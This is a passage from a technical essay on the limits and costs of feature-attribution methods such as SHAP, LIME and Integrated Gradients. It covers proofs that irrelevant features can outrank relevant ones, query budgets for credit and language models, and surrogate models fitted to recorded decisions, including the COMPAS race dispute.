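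SHAP with conditioning and LIME also fall outside the theorem, but they can still fail to tell the two lenders apart. If LIME switches features off by setting them to 0, it queries the lenders only at incomes of 0 and 1, where they agree, so its coefficients are the same for both. SHAP with conditioning also gives both lenders the same attributions if everyone in the data has an income of 0 or 1, because the lenders then agree about every person. A version of LIME that makes very small changes to income would tell the lenders apart, because its coefficients approach the gradient.

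Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that even an average of zero over the real data isn't enough to justify this. SHAP with independent replacement also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can cancel out the feature's real effect. The paper also shows that a small average does justify dropping the feature if the average covers those artificial combinations too. This result helps a developer simplify a model, but an applicant can't use it to interpret a zero in her own list of attributions.

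Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the attribution methods on neural networks trained on real data, checking each inference against the network's behavior. They report the results as ROC curves, which plot the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the user's threshold varies, with random guessing on the diagonal. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing. This is evidence that the problem described by the theorem occurs in practice and not only in contrived models. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is, because the paper gives no summary scores for the curves.

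### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. To find out whether the applicant would score higher with an income of 1.5 and the same savings, a user can enter those figures into the toy model. It returns 1.5, so a single query answers the question, while no list of attributions could guarantee a correct answer.

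Broader questions take more queries. Whether any raise of up to 1 would lower her score depends on the model's output at every income between 1 and 2. Testing 10 of those incomes could miss a narrow dip between two of them, though testing more makes a miss less likely. A lender running its own credit model can easily run the extra queries, but an outsider who pays for each query or has a daily limit may not be able to.

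The method requires query access but not the model's weights. It also works with a service that returns only approvals and refusals, if the question is whether a particular change would reverse the decision. Recorded decisions aren't enough unless they include someone who differs from the applicant only by that change. The applicant normally has no query access, so she depends on the lender to query the model for her.

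This weakens the case for giving her attributions instead. A lender that computes SHAP values by sending the model altered inputs already has the access it needs to answer her question directly. Attributions are more useful when nobody knows what she will ask, since a lender can't list the answers to every possible question in one letter.

A user who queries the model directly still has to decide which other inputs to change. If the model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, a raise would alter both, so the user has to change both in the query. Changing income alone describes an applicant who can't exist, and the model's answer may be worthless.

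### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

A separate group of proofs compares SHAP values with the logical reasons for a decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

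*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example, to which I have added loan labels. Suppose a lender gives everyone with a guarantor a score of 1. People without a guarantor score 1.5 if they have high savings and −0.5 if they have low savings. The four combinations of guarantor and savings are equally common, so the average score is 0.75.

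In one example, an applicant with a guarantor and high savings scores 1. With a guarantor, she would score 1 whatever her savings, so the guarantor is relevant and her savings are irrelevant. SHAP gives the guarantor 0 and savings 0.25. Learning about the guarantor first raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1. Learning about her savings first raises it from 0.75 to 1.25, and learning about the guarantor then lowers it to 1. SHAP averages the guarantor's two effects, +0.25 and -0.25, to get 0. A reader of the SHAP values would conclude that the guarantor made no difference, although without one she would have scored 1.5.

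The values are exact and the features are independent, so neither sampling error nor correlation explains this result. Independence also means that both versions of SHAP agree. The result doesn't depend on yes-or-no features either. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model, with a limit on its steepness, for which SHAP also gives the only relevant feature a value of 0.

To find out how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva examined all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and return yes or no. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 predictions to explain.

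| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger value, ignoring sign, than a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| A relevant feature gets zero and an irrelevant one doesn't, for the same input | 3.96% | 5,728 |

The 99.67% is less alarming than it looks. Suppose a lender approves only people with both high income and high savings, and an applicant has high income but low savings. Her low savings alone guarantee a refusal, so her income is irrelevant by this definition. If all combinations are equally common, SHAP gives income +0.125 and savings −0.375. Most people would find it sensible to say that her income counted in her favor but her savings counted more strongly against her.

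The misrankings are more troubling. In over 1,500 cases, every irrelevant feature got a larger absolute value than every relevant one. In one of them, the model approves anybody who has the first feature, which might again be a guarantor. The applicant has no guarantor, but the model approves her because of her exact combination of three other features. Changing any one of those three would lead to a refusal, whereas adding a guarantor would change nothing. SHAP gives the missing guarantor −0.172 and each of the other features 0.120. The negative sign makes sense, because lacking a guarantor lowers her expected chance of approval. But someone who reads only the top-ranked feature would see one that could not have changed the decision.

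Random functions of four features aren't much like credit models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The same researchers also trained decision trees on six public datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3% and 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset. No relevant feature got a score of exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with the fourth problem in the table exist for every even number of features from four upward, but the proof doesn't show how common they are.

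### A flaw or a different question?

One could object that SHAP was never meant to identify relevant features in this sense. Huang and Marques-Silva mention a version of this objection, noting that some explanation methods aim to rank features by importance rather than select a sufficient set. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average among the features. It gives zero to a feature that the model never uses, but it can give a nonzero value to one that the model uses only for other people. In the guarantor example, SHAP compares the applicant with an average that includes people without a guarantor, whose scores are affected by savings.

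This reply is correct about definitions. Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP values misleading whenever the features with a value of zero are not exactly the irrelevant ones, so any method with a different aim is misleading by definition. But the reply doesn't help a lender that presents the largest SHAP values as the reasons for its decision. The applicant will reasonably assume that these reasons had something to do with the outcome, and the proofs show that she can be wrong.

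Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defense of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. They answer that popularity can't show that a method is rigorous, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. This seems too broad, because a biologist who uses SHAP to choose which genes to study, and then tests them in the laboratory, has not relied on the SHAP values as proof.

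*Explainable AI needs formalization* uses "irrelevant" in yet another sense, to mean that a feature has no statistical association with the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The noise input in Schwarzenberg and Castle's model is one such feature. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME all give these features credit.

### Changing what a coalition is worth

The proposed repair still uses Shapley values but computes them from a different payoff. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the use of expected predictions, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) implements an alternative in which a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't.

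In the guarantor example, the guarantor alone is worth 1 and savings alone are worth 0. Savings add nothing whether they come before or after the guarantor, so the guarantor gets 1 and savings get 0. In general, a feature gets zero under the new payoff exactly when it is irrelevant.

The repair loses some information an applicant might want. The new values are never negative, so they don't separate facts that helped her from facts that hurt her. They add up to 1 instead of a number of points. With numerical scores, someone must also choose how much a score can change before it counts as a different prediction.

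Checking a guarantee for every possible input is impractical for complex models, so a tool called nuSHAP can check it on a sample instead, either the altered inputs that SHAP generates or the model's training data. Training data can make the test too easy to pass. If nobody else in that data has the applicant's exact income, the data contains no counterexample to the claim that her income guarantees her score, so income appears sufficient on its own.

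Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, giving both tools the same sampled inputs. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for a dataset about people's incomes and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which fits most of the results but not the one for iris flowers. The low overlap confirms that the choice of payoff affects the rankings on real data. The experiment had no independent measure of how good an explanation is, so it can't show which ranking is better.

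## How many queries an explanation takes, and which inputs it asks about

Computing the attribution for one loan applicant can take 50 calls to the model or more than 100,000, depending on the settings. The table gives the number of calls under common settings for a credit model with 10 features and for one with 100.

| Method | Calls, 10 features | Calls, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with the model's weights, 50 points | 50 gradient calls | 50 gradient calls |
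| Integrated Gradients estimated from queries, 50 points | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| LIME, default for tables | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| SHAP, one order and its reverse for each of 100 background rows | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
| SHAP, every coalition with 100 background rows | 102,400 | about 10³² |

The 50 points assumed here for Integrated Gradients are within the usual range of 20 to 300. LIME's total doesn't depend on the number of features, but with more features there are fewer perturbed inputs per coefficient. SHAP takes the most queries because its total is the number of coalitions times the number of background rows.

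### A published case

Hwang and colleagues used Kernel SHAP to explain a model's predictions for 9,000 people in Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset with 10 features. With 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, each explanation required about 102,400 completed inputs, or about 920 million in total. The job took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor, just under 10 seconds per person.

A lender that runs its own model can easily spare ten seconds. An outsider limited to one query a second would wait 28 hours for one explanation and, at a hundredth of a cent per query, pay about $10. Sending many inputs in one request saves time but may not save money, because an outside provider may still bill for each input, as *Less is More* (2025) notes.

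The 1,024 coalitions already covered every combination of the 10 features, so the only way to improve accuracy was to add background rows, each of which required 1,024 more queries. Using all of the roughly 36,000 training rows would have taken about 37 million queries per person, or nearly an hour at the same speed.

### Why exact values are expensive

Each added feature doubles the number of coalitions, so 20 features have about a million and 30 have about a billion. Someone with only query access who knows nothing about the model has to query them all to get exact Shapley values, because every coalition has a nonzero weight in the formula and the result depends on all of them.

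Having the model's weights doesn't solve the problem in general. Computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. When the reference is the average over all possible inputs, this can be shown with a model that returns 1 if a set of yes-or-no facts satisfies some formula and 0 otherwise. By completeness, anyone who could compute the model's SHAP values quickly could also quickly work out its average prediction. Multiplying that average by the number of possible inputs gives the number of solutions. Nobody knows a fast way to count solutions for every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

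Linear models and decision trees are much easier to explain, and so are models whose features interact only in pairs. For models with only pairwise interactions, one feature order and its reverse are enough for each background row. If the credit model were this simple, explaining it would take about 2,000 queries instead of 102,400, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a model is.

### Getting more from each query

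For other models, the software has to sample coalitions, and as with background rows, halving the typical error takes four times as many.

Choosing the coalitions better can improve on this. With 10 features, about 39% of Kernel SHAP's random draws have exactly one feature known or exactly one unknown. A newer estimator, Leverage SHAP, draws coalitions according to their leverage, a measure of how much one observation can affect a fitted regression. In this regression, that makes every coalition size equally likely, so the share of draws with exactly one feature known or exactly one unknown falls to 22%.

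Choosing better background rows also helps, since each row left out saves 1,024 queries in the credit case. Hwang and colleagues tested "compress then explain", which looks for a small set of rows that together resemble the full data. It could make the sizes of the attributions vary less between runs, but the rankings varied about as much as with random rows.

Regression MSR gets more information from the model's answers by fitting decision trees to the payoffs of the sampled coalitions. It computes the trees' SHAP values with TreeSHAP, then corrects those values using the differences between the trees' predictions and the real payoffs. Unlike the linear surrogate in Kernel SHAP, trees can represent interactions between features.

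These estimators all draw coalitions without considering what the model has already returned. *ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses each result to choose the next query. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts every coalition's payoff and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then queries the coalition whose payoff would most reduce the uncertainty about the SHAP values, and refits. On problems with 8 to 101 players, this gave more accurate estimates than the best existing methods when few queries were allowed. Choosing each query also takes computation, so the method makes most sense when payoffs are slow to compute, for example when each one requires retraining a model, and is hardly necessary for a credit model that scores 10,000 rows a second.

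### Explainers trained in advance

A lender that has to explain every decision can train a second neural network, called an explainer, to predict the attributions. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how FastSHAP does this. At each training step, it draws some inputs and coalitions and queries the model for their payoffs. It then adjusts the explainer so that the attributions of the features in each coalition add up more closely to that coalition's payoff. After training, one pass through the explainer produces all the attributions, and the software shifts them to satisfy completeness.

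This moves most of the queries to the training stage, and FastSHAP makes new ones at every step. That took too much computation for Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, who study vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their method, Seq2SHAP, queries the model on a fixed set of coalitions for each training example and stores the outputs. It computes Kernel SHAP estimates from them and trains the explainer to reproduce those estimates. Each new explanation then takes two runs of the model and one of the explainer, while Kernel SHAP can take thousands of runs of the model. This makes Seq2SHAP 187 times faster than Kernel SHAP at explaining a new input.

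Training an explainer saves queries only if the user needs enough explanations. Suppose training uses 10,000 examples with 1,000 coalitions each, for a total of 10 million queries. If an ordinary explanation takes 1,000 queries, the trained explainer saves queries overall only after about 10,000 explanations. A large bank would soon reach that number, but an auditor with 50 cases would not. The bank would also have to train a new explainer whenever it retrained its credit model, because the old explainer would describe the old model.

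FastSHAP needs only query access, but Seq2SHAP reads the model's internal states, so customers of a hosted service can't use it. Neither method shows when the explainer is wrong about an unusual applicant. The attributions add up correctly even when it is wrong, because the software forces them to.

### Inputs that could not occur

Many of these queries describe applicants who couldn't exist. Suppose that the 10 features of a credit model include income, monthly debt payments and the ratio between the two. These three values are sure to be consistent only if they all come from the applicant or all come from the background row, as they do in 256 of the 1,024 coalitions. In the other 768, which account for about 77,000 of the 102,400 queries, the ratio will almost never match the other two figures.

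*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that detect attacks in network traffic. Traffic data follow strict rules. For example, an average must lie between the minimum and the maximum, and some markers can appear only in traffic that uses a particular protocol. Standard explainers break these rules when they change one value and leave the others alone.

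If an explainer queries a model only on valid inputs, two models that give the same answers to all valid inputs get the same explanation. If it also queries impossible inputs, a different answer to just one of them can change the explanation. A lender could exploit this by changing its model's answers only for impossible applicants, which would alter the explanations without altering any real decision.

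El-Mahmoud and colleagues then built versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT that take the rules into account, and compared them with the standard versions on four datasets. Their version of LIME draws categories from the training data and repairs any perturbed input that breaks a rule. In 6 of 12 comparisons, standard LIME picked the same top features on every run, which gave it an overlap score of 1. In those six, the rule-aware version scored between 0.39 and 0.86, with an average of 0.575.

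The perfect scores therefore depended on which inputs LIME used. This doesn't show that the new version explains the models better, because that version changes both the sampling and the repairs and may just be noisier. The researchers also checked whether replacing the top-ranked features with their averages changed the prediction in line with the attributions. For neural networks, the correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07 for LIME but only from 0.63 to 0.62 for SHAP. This test is also hard to interpret, because replacing features with averages can itself create impossible traffic.

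An input can satisfy every rule and still have a combination of values that never occurs on a real network. The researchers leave that problem to separate tests. Their version of Integrated Gradients uses a real training example as its baseline, but some points on the path may still be invalid.

A service that checks its inputs may reject impossible ones, which leaves gaps in the calculation. In the toy loan model, the score is the smaller of income and savings, and SHAP gives each feature half a point when the background person has neither. If the service rejects anyone with savings but no income, the score for savings alone is missing, and the only order left adds income before savings. Income then adds nothing and savings add the whole point, so an auditor who used only that order would attribute the entire score to savings.

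Leaving out the rejected background rows causes a similar problem, because the auditor then averages different coalitions over different people. The problem is worse if the service returns "declined" instead of an error, since the auditor could mistake a failed validity check for a credit decision.

The simplest remedy is again to group related features. Treating income, debt payments and their ratio as one feature leaves 8 features and 256 coalitions, which reduces the number of queries to 25,600. No coalition then combines values of these three from different inputs.

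### Turning a language model's answer into a number

All of these calculations need a number, but a language model returns text. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, get one from the probabilities that the model itself gives to each token. They ask which sentences of a supplied text led the model to its answer. The payoff of a set of sentences S is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens when the model sees only those sentences:

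$$v(S)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(r_t \mid Q, S, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

Here Q is the question and r₁ to r_T are the tokens of the original answer. A sentence matters if removing it makes that answer less likely.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) needs only the text of the model's answers. It queries the model again with part of the prompt removed and uses a second model to measure how similar the new answer is to the original. This works with any service, but the similarity score can miss a change in the decision. "The applicant qualifies" and "the applicant does not qualify" share most of their words, so a similarity model might rate them as close even though the decisions are opposite. A third option is to ask the language model for a numerical score.

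Token probabilities usually give the most information per call, but the main providers now restrict them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Google's Gemini models in July 2025. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that those two models didn't return them, and the reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a request for them as an input it doesn't permit.

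OpenAI's support for token probabilities is less clear. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, users reported getting some token probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but requests for more than one alternative token often failed. One user quoted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, users can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so these two probably don't return token probabilities. The vendor EvoLink also reports that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them. Users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so those models may still return some.

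Even where probabilities are available, they may not be the ones needed. Pan and colleagues need the probability of a fixed answer after the prompt changes, whereas the forum users got probabilities for text the model had just generated. Restricting the model to a one-word answer such as yes or no largely avoids this problem.

If the model doesn't return probabilities, a user can estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. If the model approves an applicant about half the time, 100 calls estimate that rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points. A prompt with six sections has 64 coalitions, so repeating each one 100 times would take 6,400 calls instead of 64.

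### When the same prompt gets different answers

Hosted language models usually choose their words partly at random, which can break completeness. With two features, the payoff of the first feature alone is added to its own attribution and subtracted from the other's, each time with a weight of one half, so it normally cancels in the total. But if the software queries that coalition twice and gets 0.6 and then 0.7, the total is off by 0.05.

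Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing the answer for each coalition and reusing it, which also saves calls. They tested several versions with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms. For 10 symptoms, the number of calls works out as follows:

| Version | Calls |
|---|---|
| All coalitions, with a new call every time | 10,240 |
| All coalitions, with stored answers | 1,024 |
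| Coalitions within a sliding window of three neighboring symptoms | 36, with stored answers |
| Removing one symptom at a time | 11 |

Naudot and colleagues compared the versions that need fewer calls with the first one. The version with stored answers agreed with it most consistently as the number of symptoms changed, and removing one symptom at a time was the least consistent. However, the first version's attributions are partly random, so a mismatch doesn't show which version is off. Storing answers also hides real variation, because the attributions add up perfectly but describe only one set of random answers. The researchers warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several calls per coalition gives a better picture but takes proportionally more calls.

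Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, explain the variation itself. They find ambiguous phrases in a prompt, generate possible clarifications of each, and use Shapley values to show how much each phrase contributes to the uncertainty about the answer. The model has to answer every combination of clarifications several times. With two clarifications per phrase and 10 answers per combination, two phrases take 40 calls and five take 320. The result could show an applicant which part of her application to clarify, but not which part led to a refusal.

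Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10 and divided the score among the reports' six or seven risk headings. They ran the whole explanation 30 times on the 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. Credit risks averaged 4.04 points, and market and liquidity risks averaged 2.75. These two headings kept their ranks in every run. The next three all averaged about 1 point and typically moved by up to one place in the ranking.

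The ranking is stable, but it probably doesn't describe how the text affects the model's score. For the two banks in the study, Chen and Guo showed the model the full report, with no text removed, and asked it in a single prompt to estimate the score for every combination of headings. They also told the model in the prompt to use the full scale and to give generic risks a score of 0. That may explain why the heading "General Risk Factors" got only 0.22 points, a result Chen and Guo credit to the model's judgment.

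Their third case, which measured how the shoe company Crocs's risks changed between its 2020 and 2021 reports, shows why this shortcut is risky. When they put all the combinations in one query, the model rated one report as riskier and gave every combination the same sign. So they queried each combination separately, which took about 129 seconds per explanation, compared with 10 seconds for Silicon Valley Bank. The separate queries gave economic risks an attribution of −0.70, even though the overall change was +5.33.

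### Long prompts

A prompt with thousands of tokens has far too many coalitions to test, so researchers usually remove sentences or sections instead of single tokens. Pan and colleagues scored sentences using very few queries. Their method keeps a running estimate of each sentence's contribution and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Before each query, it uses the estimate and its uncertainty to draw a random value for each sentence, then includes only the sentences with positive values. It updates the estimates from the model's response. Sentences that seem useful therefore appear in more queries, but uncertain ones can still be included.

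They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. To judge an explanation, they measured how similar the model's answer stayed without the top-ranked sentences. A lower number is better, because it means that the method found sentences the answer depended on. These are the results for the top three sentences on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts:

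| Method | 20 calls | 40 calls | 60 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.464 | 0.421 | 0.418 |
| SHAP | 0.598 | 0.471 | 0.444 |
| ContextCite, which fits a linear surrogate to random subsets | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.529 |

Choosing the queries adaptively helped most at 20 calls, and on this dataset the new method did better with 40 calls than SHAP did with 60. The comparison with ContextCite is less fair because it used a different payoff. In a separate check of 200 questions with 40 calls each, people had marked the new method's top sentence as a supporting fact for 78% of the questions, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for a random ranking. The advantage disappeared on news summaries, where both methods scored about 0.48 at 40 calls. Pan and colleagues expect SHAP and ContextCite to match or beat the new method when the budget is large.

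A score for each sentence can't show that several sentences matter only in combination. *SPEX* (2025) looks for such combinations. In a text of 128 sentences, it ranked the three that people had labeled as jointly important first among about 341,000 possible groups of three. It doesn't test every group, but it still needs many calls to the model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the model's answers and reads the important combinations from the trees, which works because important large combinations usually contain smaller ones that also matter. It reproduced the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately.

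Removing parts one by one can also take many queries. *Less is More* ranks the parts of an input by repeatedly looking for the best one to add next. With 49 parts, the standard way of doing this takes up to 2,500 queries, and the paper's method takes at most 1,660. The paper recommends its method for offline audits, not for expensive commercial services.

### What 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries buy

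Suppose an auditor has a set of background rows and can query a credit model that takes 10 features and returns a numerical score. Going through the features in one order and then in reverse takes 20 queries per background row. Assume that the resulting estimate of a feature's contribution typically varies by 10 points from row to row. The table also shows what the same number of queries achieves with the other methods, and with a language model whose prompt has six sections.

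| Budget | SHAP: background rows | SHAP: typical error | Integrated Gradients: points on the path | LIME: share of the default sample | Language model: full sets of 64 coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4.5 points | 5 | 2% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.4 points | 50 | 20% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.4 points | 500 | 200% | 156 |

For the applicant whose income counted for −12 points and savings for −3, the gap is 9 points. With 100 queries, the typical error in that gap is about 6 points if the errors in the two attributions are independent, so the auditor couldn't be confident that income mattered more. With 1,000 queries, the error falls to 2 points, which is small enough to rank the two. The extra accuracy from 10,000 queries mainly helps with features whose attributions are close together.

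An auditor with 10,000 queries could instead query all 1,024 coalitions, but only for 9 background rows. Using so few rows could cause an error as large as 3.3 points. Using many rows, each with a new random order and its reverse, is usually better.

With only 100 queries, the auditor will probably learn more by changing one feature at a time and recording the model's output, since trying five other values for each of the 10 features takes only 50 queries. For the language model, 100 calls cover all 64 coalitions once and leave 36. The auditor should use some of those to repeat the full prompt and see how much its score varies. If it varies by 2 points from call to call, an attribution of 1 point from a single pass through the coalitions means very little.

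## Experiments with recorded decisions only

A regulator may have a lender's file of past applicants and their scores but no way to query the model. Suppose that for each person on file, income, savings and score are the same number. At least four rules fit the file perfectly. The table shows what each rule implies for an applicant with income 1 and savings 1, using a person with no income or savings as the reference.

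| Lender's rule | Her score | Shapley attributions (income, savings) | Her score if she lost her savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Savings only | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Other rules besides these four also fit the records. Adding any multiple of the difference between income and savings to a rule leaves every recorded score unchanged, because that difference is 0 for everyone on file. A lender that triples income and subtracts twice the savings would have produced the same file, with attributions of 3 for income and −2 for savings.

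Adding more records doesn't help if each new person's income also equals their savings. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that when incompatible explanations imply the same observations, we can't decide between them by collecting more observations of the same kind. An analyst can choose the simplest rule, but that doesn't show that the lender uses it. The analyst would learn more from one query about a person with income and no savings than from any number of further records of this kind.

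### Explaining a surrogate instead

The usual workaround is to train a surrogate on the recorded decisions and run SHAP on that. *Attention-like feature explanation for tabular data* (2021) suggests training a surrogate when someone has a dataset but not the model. The surrogate accepts unlimited queries, so its SHAP values can be exact, but they are right for the lender's model only if the two models respond alike to the inputs that SHAP generates. Many of those inputs are combinations of values that nobody on file has. *Explainable AI Approaches* (2021), a survey, notes the related drawback that decision trees with different structures can imitate the same model.

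Similar columns cause almost as much trouble as identical ones, which are rare in real data. Suppose the lender's score is the applicant's income, scores have a standard deviation of 1, and income and savings typically differ by 0.1. A surrogate that averages income and savings is typically off by 0.05, so it explains 99.75% of the variation in the scores. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. For an applicant who is 1 above average on both features, the lender's model therefore gives income a SHAP value of 1 and savings 0. The surrogate gives each 0.5, so half the credit goes to a feature that the lender ignores.

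The small part of a model's behavior that a surrogate misses can also be important. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compared neural networks with surrogates fitted to their predictions. Some surrogates matched a network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. Several predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Files that contain only approvals and refusals are even harder to work with. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested local surrogates, the kind LIME uses, after fitting them to a neural network's yes-or-no answers around 50 cases near its decision boundary, which is also where applicants who narrowly miss approval fall. Close to the case, where accuracy matters most, the surrogate's average squared error in predicting those answers was 0.2025, barely better than the 0.25 it would score by always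 answering 50%. Further away, the error was 0.0589.

A surrogate trained on decisions also explains a different output from one trained on scores. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that Shapley explanations of the same model's probability, log-odds and final decision can differ in their top features and even in the signs of their attributions.

The best evidence in favor of surrogates comes from *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), which used them in place of slow computer simulations. Surrogates with similar predictions tended to have similar SHAP values, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the two kinds of similarity. The paper argues that if several different types of surrogate agree, they are unlikely to share the same error. That is reasonable for a simulator, because researchers can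 run it on combinations of inputs from across the whole range. Agreement is weaker evidence when the surrogates are fitted to a lender's past decisions. If no applicant on file has income without savings, every surrogate has to extrapolate to such people, and several might make the same error. Surrogates may also disagree, since *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that models with comparable performance often have contradictory explanations.

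### Two scores that researchers could imitate and one that they couldn't

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) tested surrogates on real files without querying the original models. The surrogate adds up one curve per feature, with optional terms for pairs of features. Without the pair terms, an analyst can read SHAP values straight from the curves.

The researchers could check the result in two cases. The first was a published rule that estimates whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They applied the rule to 126,457 recorded stops with 40 features. The surrogate recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 exactly and gave every other feature 0.

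The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The file had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The surrogate relied on those eight and gave almost no weight to the others, which included race and sex. This is good evidence that records can sometimes reveal which features a model uses. The method worked because the files contained the relevant features, the scores followed fairly simple rules, and no close substitutes for those features confused the result.

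The method failed on COMPAS, a proprietary score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The surrogate's predictions were typically off by 2 points, as were those of a linear model and a random forest. Training on 1,000 people instead of nearly 7,000 raised the error only to 2.1, and adding 3,000 people lowered it only to 1.98, so a shortage of similar records did not explain the failure.

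They suspected that features were missing, so they devised a test that compares the surrogate's errors with those of a second model, trained on the same features to predict what people actually did. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, both models should do badly on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to 0 for the other scores. But the test can't detect a feature that affects the score without predicting the outcome, and an auditor may especially want to find such a feature.

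### Opposite conclusions about race from the same file

The file came from ProPublica, a news organization that reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Part of its evidence was a regression in which race was a significant predictor of the score, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduced that result but rejected ProPublica's conclusion. ProPublica had assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line. If it doesn't, the regression can attribute part of the effect of age to race, because Black defendants in the data were younger on average.

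Rudin and colleagues estimated the effect of age from the lowest score at each age. They assumed that the score adds separate terms for its inputs, and that only age and age at first arrest can lower it. The lowest scores should then belong to people whose other inputs don't raise the score. The resulting line falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that.

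They subtracted this effect and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race:

| Type of model | Typical error without race | Typical error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

For every surrogate in the table that used race, another fitted almost as well without it, which undermines ProPublica's inference. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a surrogate may fit well without race even if COMPAS uses race or close substitutes for it. The file also lacked all 12 questionnaire items about work and education and all 10 about drug use, which may be related to race.

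The company that owns COMPAS later provided a rare partial check. The formula in its guide shows a straight-line effect of age, but *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes the company's reply that this was an informal description that left out "appropriate variable transformations". Rudin and colleagues take this to mean that age probably has a curved effect, as they had inferred. The company also told them that the score counts arrests, whereas they had used charges. Switching to arrests made the pattern for criminal history somewhat clearer.

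Outsiders may not know which columns belong in the surrogate. Several papers described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of them measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score.

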